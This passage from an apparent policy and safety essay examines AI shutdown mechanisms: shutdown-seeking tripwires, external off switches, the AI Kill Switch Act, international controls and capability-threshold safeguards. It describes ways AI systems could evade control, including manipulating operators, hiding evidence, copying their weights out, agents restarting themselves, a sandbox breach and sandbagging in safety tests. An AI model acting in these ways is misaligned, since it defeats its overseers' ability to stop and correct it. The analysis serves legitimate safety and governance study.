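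Ruling this out requires that no ability rise by more than three points from one model to the next, so that a system below 5 is still below 8 after the next step. Designers can allow for larger steps by opening the exits at 3, but many systems that pose no danger would then shut themselves down.

Suppose the designers overlooked a fourth ability, coordinating with other agents. A system could reach 9 in coordination while staying below 5 in everything else. It would be dangerous but have no exit, so assumption (a) would be false. OpenAI's sandbox had a similar gap in the Hugging Face incident. Conitzer notes that developers might be lucky, because another ability might open an exit first. If software skill had reached 6 by the time coordination reached 7, the system would have shut itself down. A dangerous combination of abilities, each below 5, would also have no exit unless someone had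 foreseen it and built one.

### Harmful ways of getting shut down

A system whose goal is to be shut down would have an incentive to manipulate people into turning it off. Soares and his co-authors opposed shutdown-seeking systems for this reason. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of a system that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures until someone stops it.

They reply that this is a safe way to fail, since the system is off and its developers can try again. The developers could also respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the system's computing power until it was almost off and could do nothing to speed up the process. The system would then reach its goal sooner by doing its job.

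This answer works well when the harm is a few unpleasant pictures, but much less well when the system could cause a blackout, because even the first failure would be serious. A slow shutdown is also hard to stick to in an emergency, because the operators would want to stop the system at once. A system that could predict this would have a reason to create emergencies.

The goal of shutting down might also encourage a system to learn the skills its designers fear, such as hacking, since it needs them to reach the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that this adds to the danger, because hacking is useful for most goals and this system would hack only to shut itself down. That may be true of a system that can shut itself down as soon as it learns to hack, but one that has only partly learned might practise on other people's computers.

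Conitzer also notes that, just before pressing the button, a system might create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off, or delay while it arranges the world to suit its plan. He proposes including speed and minimal side effects in the goal, but admits that these are hard to specify precisely. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking system would want any helpers it built to be safe, and so might make them shutdown-seeking too. This is doubtful, because the system has no reason to care what its helpers do once it is off.

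### Goals that training fails to instil

All three proposals are theoretical, and none of the papers reports training such a system. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might learn the goal of pressing the button instead of the goal of shutting down. It could then disconnect the button and press it without shutting down. It might also learn to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to get someone to keep restarting it.

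Conitzer gives an example closer to current models. Suppose a developer has trained a model to complete every objective it receives, and then tells it to shut down if it can and otherwise to be helpful. The model might put off the shutdown until it finished the secondary task as well as possible, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way. He also considers whether a very capable system might develop its own goals, such as survival. He grants that this may seem fanciful for today's AI, but thinks people are likely to misjudge the thinking of systems at or above human level.

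Developers can test for the goal. They could give a system with a software rating of 4 a shutdown button that unlocks at 3 and see whether the system presses it. If it doesn't, the training has failed. If it does, the result is encouraging but doesn't show what a system rated 9 would do, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about shutdown in general, the weaker system never had a real chance to do anything else. A system that secretly wanted to survive might also press the button to pass the test, if it expected its developers to switch it back on.

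### What developers would do after a shutdown

Assumption (d) depends on how developers respond when a system shuts itself down. They lose a model that may have been very expensive to train, and they can get it back by making the inner sandbox a little stronger. Conitzer thinks restarting the system may be reasonable if they first study what happened and learn something that justifies going on. If they restart it immediately behind a stronger barrier, the fail-safe has served no purpose.

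In the example, raising the exits from 5 to 7 would leave only one point between shutdown and danger. OpenAI's decision to resume testing before the Hugging Face breach, despite earlier warnings, suggests that developers do face this temptation.

Competition also pushes companies to leave out the shutdown goal, because a model with that goal might stop in the middle of a job. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking systems to check their training methods, then use the same methods to build systems with ordinary goals for customers. They acknowledge that the customers' systems would then have no tripwire.

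Conitzer also considers whether the system would waste time trying to break out. He thinks designers can ensure that it soon gives up and gets to work. For example, if it has a 1 percent chance of breaking out in the next hour but can guarantee its own shutdown by finishing its task that afternoon, the task is the better choice.

### Dependence on a system that later stops

A system might find an exit only after years of use, when people depend on it heavily. Its operators could go back to an earlier model that never found the exit. But Conitzer points out that this might not help if the system succeeded because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, since earlier models could then use the discovery too. He suggests exits that a system will either get through right away or never get through, which rules out codes it could crack over several years.

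The objection is serious because switching a system off is safe only if people can manage without it. Copies of the same model would also tend to trigger their shutdowns at about the same time, so a hospital that kept a second copy as a backup might lose both. The hospital could reduce the risk by keeping a different, simpler system ready, as it would for any machine that might break down.

### How far the scheme escapes the dependence argument

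Conitzer's design doesn't need an overall capability score, because each exit responds to a particular ability. The designers also don't have to measure a system before they run it.

The design can also provide part of the missing upper bound. If a system's goal is to leave, and it has had a fair chance to do so but is still inside, it probably can't use any of the exits. In the example, this would put all three of its ratings below 5. An ordinary failed test is much weaker evidence, because the system may not be cooperating in Mahran's sense. The shutdown goal is a way to obtain that cooperation.

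This evidence becomes less reliable once the system stops looking for an exit, which Conitzer proposes as a way to avoid wasted effort. If someone then gives the system a new tool, it may be able to use an exit without knowing that it can. Operators would have to prompt it to try again after every such change.

The designers still need to know every dangerous ability and the order in which systems acquire abilities. The puzzles about other minds protect against manipulation only if systems can solve them before they can manipulate people. A language model that had read a great deal of persuasive writing might learn to manipulate people first. The website is a safer exit because visiting a page is one of the simplest things a system can do with web access. Designers could check the order for other abilities on weaker systems, but only up to the level those systems reach.

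The scheme also replaces a question about capability with one about propensity. A system won't press the button if it can't reach it, or if it is capable but never acquired the goal of pressing it. Conitzer himself warns that the scheme should not make developers confident enough to rush ahead.

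## Switching off from outside: computing power, operators and law

Conitzer's design relies on a system that presses its own button. Operators can also cut off the chips or electricity of a system that won't stop itself. No AI system can compute without them, however capable it is. External shutdown therefore seems to be an exception to premise 1 of the dependence argument, which holds that a shutdown mechanism works only below some level of capability. Whether it is an exception depends on whose machines the system runs on.

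### What a running agent depends on

A language model on its own only produces output. If someone asks it to send an email, it writes a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. An agent repeats this exchange many times. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez stresses that the program is conventional software, so ordinary measures such as revoking a password or closing an account will stop the program whatever the model writes. He identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent.

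| What someone cuts off | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Access to tools and accounts | The organisation using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | That organisation or its cloud company | A new copy of the program on another server |
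| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with some actions already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already sold, because export controls cover only their purchase |
| The electricity | The utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already set in motion elsewhere |

Operators can also slow a system without stopping it. Suppose an agent takes ten steps a minute and its overseer needs five minutes to work out what it is doing. The agent takes 50 more steps in that time, or only five if the provider cuts its computing power to a tenth.

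Switches inside the chips are still proposals. Perez cites one from 2024 by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in which a security module lets a chip work only while it holds a valid licence key, which has to be renewed periodically. With a seven-day licence, a regulator could stop the chip within a week by refusing to renew the key, without having to get a message to the chip. The normally closed circuit in an emergency stop button works the same way, since a broken connection has the same effect as an order to stop. However, an outage of more than a week at the licensing office would stop every chip that depended on it. A longer licence would allow more time for repairs but would also let a dangerous system run for longer.

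### A model on its operator's own machines

External shutdown is simplest when one company runs the model on servers it controls. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1.

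Anthropic could withdraw these models as easily as less capable ones, even though they were among the most capable in existence. A model that receives no requests produces no output, so it has no way to resist being withdrawn. Premise 1 is therefore weakest for models that run on their operator's own machines.

Whether an external shutdown works still depends on what the system can do before anyone acts. A persuasive system might convince its operators that nothing is wrong, and a deceptive one might hide the evidence they need. If the system has administrator access to the servers, it also controls the off switch. It might also copy itself to another computer before anyone decides to stop it.

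Operators can limit copying without measuring the system's abilities. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a full copy takes about four and a half hours to leave over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the hardware limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, it takes about six months. That limit holds however intelligent the system is, provided that it has no other way out and that a much smaller copy wouldn't be enough. The limit also slows the connection for legitimate users, although text needs far less capacity than weights do.

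### Agents working in other people's systems

An agent's program may run on one company's servers, call a model on another's, and use accounts at several more. Each company can stop part of the activity. During the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, but it could only defend its own systems. OpenAI could have shut the agents down completely but didn't know it needed to. Perez reports that OpenAI traced them to its own tests four days later.

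Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Even if the owner stops it after a minute, reversing the trades will be slow and expensive, and may not be fully possible.

The order of the shutdown steps can matter too. In a chemical plant, cutting the power abruptly may cause the release that the operators want to prevent. Suppose an agent has scheduled a payment for midnight. If its operator shuts down only the program, the payment still goes out, because the bank has already accepted the instruction. A better order might be to freeze the accounts, cancel scheduled jobs, save the logs and then shut down the program. But if the agent is also deleting files, the operator may have to stop it first and deal with the payment afterwards.

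The AI's capability matters more for this kind of shutdown than for shutting down a hosted model. A weak agent stops when it loses its password, but a more capable one might have already opened a second account, arranged to use another company's model, or scheduled a job that restarts it. The operator then has to find every way the agent could keep running, and may not know how many there are.

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to limit AI agents' access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes being able to cut an agent's network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. If an organisation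 could cut only the communication with the model, the agent's program might keep running on its existing instructions. If it could cut only network access, the model might still be able to direct the program by another route.

Earlier NCSC guidance, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advised organisations to decide, before deployment, who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The NCSC also recommended starting with small pilots that have clearly defined tasks.

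None of this advice requires a capability score. The NCSC wants organisations to keep checking that the autonomy they grant an agent is proportionate to the risk they are willing to accept, and they can list the permissions they have granted much more easily than the agent's abilities. But a capable agent may be able to do more with the same permissions than anyone expected, as OpenAI's agents did when they combined unknown flaws.

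### Copies held elsewhere

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off. If OpenAI removed gpt-oss from its website, everyone who had downloaded the model could still use it.

To shut down an AI that has been copied, authorities would have to find every copy. If there are 20 copies and authorities have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 100 copies, it is less than 1 percent. Authorities could also cut off the chips or electricity, but a small model runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody could disable every ordinary computer.

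This failure has little to do with how capable the model is. People can keep a weak, harmless model running for decades because they like it. Under Premise 1, a mechanism can work against systems below some level of capability, but for published weights there may be no such level. Greater capability makes the failure more dangerous. Capability also matters a great deal for a system that copies itself, because it would have to find computers, pay for them or break into them, and avoid detection without human help.

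### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A stop mechanism also works only if somebody uses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

Perez studied about 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database to see what happens when AI causes harm. Two language models from rival companies coded each report independently, and he resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded cases in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. An apology, a later repair or a lawsuit didn't count as stopping it.

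Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all of those 972 cases. In 340 of them a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, either the technology for a stop or the authority to use it was missing.

In most of the 241 cases where a system was stopped, an institution stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and infrastructure providers cut systems off in 34. Technical stops built into the system accounted for the remaining 32.

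Perez concludes that the main gap is legal, because in 506 of the 632 cases the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. That figure depends heavily on his rule of counting harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as legal gaps, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either. The two models' judgments of whether a stop was feasible also matched in only about 60 percent of cases. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many systems that somebody stopped in time.

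The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which are the closest to general AI. Of the 35 that lacked a stop, 30 lacked the technology for one. This is weak evidence about general agents, because 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. Resistance to shutdown appears in two of the 1,213 incidents: a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is much evidence about a system that plans to stay on. The study is more useful as a warning that people often fail to stop systems that don't resist.

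### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order shutdowns of AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, applies to an AI system only if it meets three conditions. The computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

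Both tests use money as a stand-in for capability. They are easy to apply, but they share the weaknesses of limits on training compute. Unlike those limits, they also allow a developer to use twice as much computing power if cloud prices halve. Capability matters only indirectly, as one of the factors that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider when updating the definitions each year.

Companies under the bill would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated approach that starts with milder measures:

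- slowing the system or reducing its computing power;
- disabling a particular capability;
- suspending the system or shutting it down;
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

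That last trigger is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users, so the requirement that any order be proportionate is an important limit. But the emergency power applies only after an incident has happened, which may be too late for a system that could do irreversible harm on its first attempt. Evidence of a credible risk can justify the graduated measures only if the Secretary's rules provide for them.

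A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the larger penalty is about 15 percent of daily revenue, which it might choose to pay for a short time.

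The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might therefore not cover the event that prompted it. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The revenue requirement would still be a problem, because an unreleased model has no customers. Even a newly released model might be exempt until the following year, unless courts counted revenue from the company's older models.

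The testing exclusion also weakens the trigger for hidden capabilities, because a model that deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation is hiding a capability during structured testing. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies might look less hard for dangerous behaviour if finding it could bring a shutdown order. Congress could preserve the incentive to look and still cover any test whose effects reach outside computers.

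The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by October 5, including two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. On November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Earlier proposals and existing law

California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and every derivative under their control. Perez notes that it also extended the requirement to operators of computing clusters, and would have made developers state in advance when they would shut a model down. It went further than H.R. 9917 by covering training, when a system may be dangerous before it has any customers.

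Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the cost test in H.R. 9917.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of those concern a system in operation, rather than its sale or the service around it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. South Korea lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnam requires developers to respond to a serious incident with measures that can include suspending the system,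 and lets the authorities demand suspension. None of the 40 provides for stopping an agent in several places at once.

The US government had no shutdown law, so it used export controls designed for another purpose to remove Fable 5. It disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the safeguard bypass behind the order was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The two sides disagreed about how capable and dangerous the model was. A power to switch off hosted models may work at any level of capability, but people still disagree about when to use it, and better measurements would help settle that.

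### Objections and replies

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. The way agents are built supports his view, because an order to a model's provider would stop the model but not the programs its customers run or the actions those programs have already started. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would carry out the orders themselves, so the bill creates no single government button. These limits are a good reason to require stops in more places, but not to leave out the one at the provider, which the Fable episode suggests can work within hours.

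Shutting down a widely used model could also do serious harm. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity. Perez imagines an agent that controls the energy supply of a country that gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants. The agent diverts power from the plants, and stopping it would leave them down for days.

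Such costs change how much evidence an official should want. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, H is the harm a shutdown would prevent and S is the harm it would cause, then a shutdown is worthwhile on average when:

p × H > S

Suppose an incident would cost $10 billion and a shutdown would cost $200 million. An official should shut the system down on any alarm with more than a 2 percent chance of being real. If businesses come to rely on the system so heavily that a shutdown costs $2 billion, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The official would have to wait for much stronger evidence, and a system that can hide evidence benefits from the delay.

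The bill's graduated measures can lower S. Disabling one capability is less disruptive than stopping the whole service, and a backup keeps essential work going. An earlier version of the same model is a poor backup if it shares the flaw that caused the alarm, so hospitals and water companies would do better with a simpler system or a manual procedure, which they also have to practise using.

An off switch may also attract attackers. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and the staff discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Someone who gained control of an AI company's shutdown mechanism could likewise disable it, or use it to cut off everyone who relied on the model. A simpler method is to fake an order. In one case Perez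 cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Under the House bill, Homeland Security would have no direct access to companies' servers, so an attacker couldn't stop every model by breaking into one government office. But a company with 90 minutes to obey has little time to check that an order is real. Signed orders would help, as signed requests did in Biyani and colleagues' experiments. A company could also require two employees to approve a complete shutdown, but each added check slows down a real emergency stop.

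Thierer also objects that companies may meet the government's standard and then stop improving, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". Supporters in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) reply that no law now guarantees that a shutdown is possible, and that good brakes let developers release products faster. Perez's survey supports the first reply for American law, and a minimum standard is worth having where there was none.

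Thierer's worry has more force if nobody tests the switch. A boiler inspector tests the valve before an emergency by having the owner lift its lever. H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but it doesn't require regular drills, and it requires an audit only after a company has carried out an emergency order. The Secretary could require drills through the rules. Without drills, a company might discover during its first real emergency that the switch leaves some servers running.

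### An international off switch

A national law can't stop a system in another country. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI research. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They argue that governments should build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it to halt frontier development.

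Later in 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspection. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so someone with 16 of them, the most allowed outside a registered facility, would need about two years at full speed to reach the 10^24 limit.

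This approach avoids having to measure general capability by setting the limit low enough that, its supporters hope, nothing beneath it is dangerous. But better training methods would make systems trained below the limit more capable. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations two years from now could achieve what takes between 10^25 and about 4 × 10^27 today. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, though inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a large data centre.

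Countries would make a very large sacrifice by giving up whatever benefits more advanced AI might bring, and the United States and China would both have to agree. People who think the risk of extinction is small will reasonably consider that too much to ask, while those who share MIRI's estimate of the danger will worry more that countries would cheat.

Ending development also leaves existing models in place. Governments that had registered the world's large data centres could order them to stop running a dangerous model. This would extend to other companies and countries the control that Anthropic had over Fable 5. Governments would have much less control over a stolen or published copy. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and the draft agreement would not require their owner to register them.

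## The case for partial safeguards tied to specific capabilities

An off switch stops everything a system does, including its useful work. AI companies rely more on narrower safeguards that each block one kind of harm and leave the rest of the system running. For example, a filter can stop a model from helping with biological weapons while still letting it write tax software.

A general AI system can cause harm only by doing something specific, such as helping someone produce a virus or breaking into a hospital's network, and each of these acts requires particular skills. Testers can check those skills one at a time, and developers can build safeguards for each one, without a score for general capability.

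The argument is strongest for misuse, where the safeguard has to stop a person rather than the model. Suppose a developer puts a filter between a model and its users to block answers about making nerve agents. Doubling the model's knowledge of chemistry would let a criminal who gets past the filter do more damage, but it wouldn't make him better at getting past it unless he has an AI to help him. Premise 1 of the dependence argument therefore applies mainly to the criminal's capability, which people have much more experience estimating.

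### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold fixed in advance. Anthropic (2026) describes this as the principle behind the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards were for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about the models that would need those safeguards.

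With this approach, people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if it does. But if a company promises to add safeguards only once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, an inconclusive test leaves the model without them.

By May 2025 Anthropic had closed this gap by requiring safeguards for any model that it couldn't show to be well below the threshold. That month it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, though it acknowledged that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model didn't require them, but it thought that models in the near future might.

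The plan for level 3, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, had four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls, which relax the filters only for customers the company has vetted;
- classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and can block them;
- slower monitoring, which examines the model's answers in more detail afterwards;
- a procedure for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and patching them quickly.

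The classifiers used for these precautions also block harmless work. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, mainly to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Unlike an off switch, a narrow safeguard can also block some requests without ending service, and apply different restrictions to different users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model answers instead. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions in those fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2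 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer tell whether its models had crossed its biology threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high, because a model that does well on written questions may still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence.

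*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

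The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

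The figure of 2.62 is close to an upper bound, which nobody has, according to the dependence argument. It limits how much the models helped people, which matters more for misuse than how much the models know. But it applies only to these models and these beginners. Of the participants with AI, 40 percent never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled user might have got much more help from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

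The trial also had too few successes to support firm conclusions. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also slow. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. If capability doubles every four months, the newest models were by then about four times as capable as those available when the trial began. Anthropic also complained that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

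### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic replaced its policy that same month. It wrote that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give decisive answers. The company could add safeguards to its own models when it only suspected they had dangerous capabilities, but that was a weak argument for asking competitors and governments to act.

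Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. The policy no longer fixes lists of controls for future levels, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

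Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version commits it to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. In one, Anthropic has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument for safety. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their safeguards.

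The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, a complaint the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be true, but dropping the commitments makes the policy less like a fail-safe, because crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards no longer stops development in most circumstances.

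Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it showed on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. This is good evidence of the company's present intentions, but a company under more pressure could choose differently.

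### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also attaches safeguards to thresholds. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra had. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

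OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The "Critical" threshold required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but did not rule out release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies of the model among these safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

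Measurement is easier in cybersecurity than in biology. If a model finds and exploits a new flaw in a test copy of real software, that result sets a lower bound on its ability, which is enough to place it above the threshold. In biology, testers cannot safely ask a model to show that it can start a pandemic. If-then commitments therefore work best when testers can safely let the model succeed and then check the result.

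But the "Critical" category has no upper limit. OpenAI knows that Astra is at least this capable, but Astra's isolation has to hold no matter how much more capable it is. Even if OpenAI is right to apply the safeguards, that doesn't establish that they are strong enough.

### Where the judgement goes

A company can solve part of the problem by applying safeguards before the measurement is settled. To safeguard Opus 4, Anthropic didn't need to know whether the model had crossed the threshold. A company could go further and apply every safeguard it has to every model. It would then need no thresholds for them, but it would block much more harmless work.

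The difficulty then reappears at the next threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the threshold for meaningfully helping someone with basic training to make a known weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Because those safeguards were already on as a precaution, the lower threshold was irrelevant, but the company still had to decide whether the model had crossed the higher one.

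Mowshowitz agreed with a similar decision about the next version. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he asked what higher score would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. Unless a company names that score in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying a threshold or choosing one after seeing the results.

For misuse, developers can partly avoid the problem by testing the safeguard instead of the model. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all those outsiders combined. A failed search for jailbreaks doesn't show that there are none, just as a model's failure on a test doesn't show that it lacks an ability. But the attackers are people, so a company can hire similar people to imitate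 them, and it can patch a jailbreak once someone finds it.

Finding a substitute for measurement is much harder when the concern is AI that speeds up AI research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for this, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

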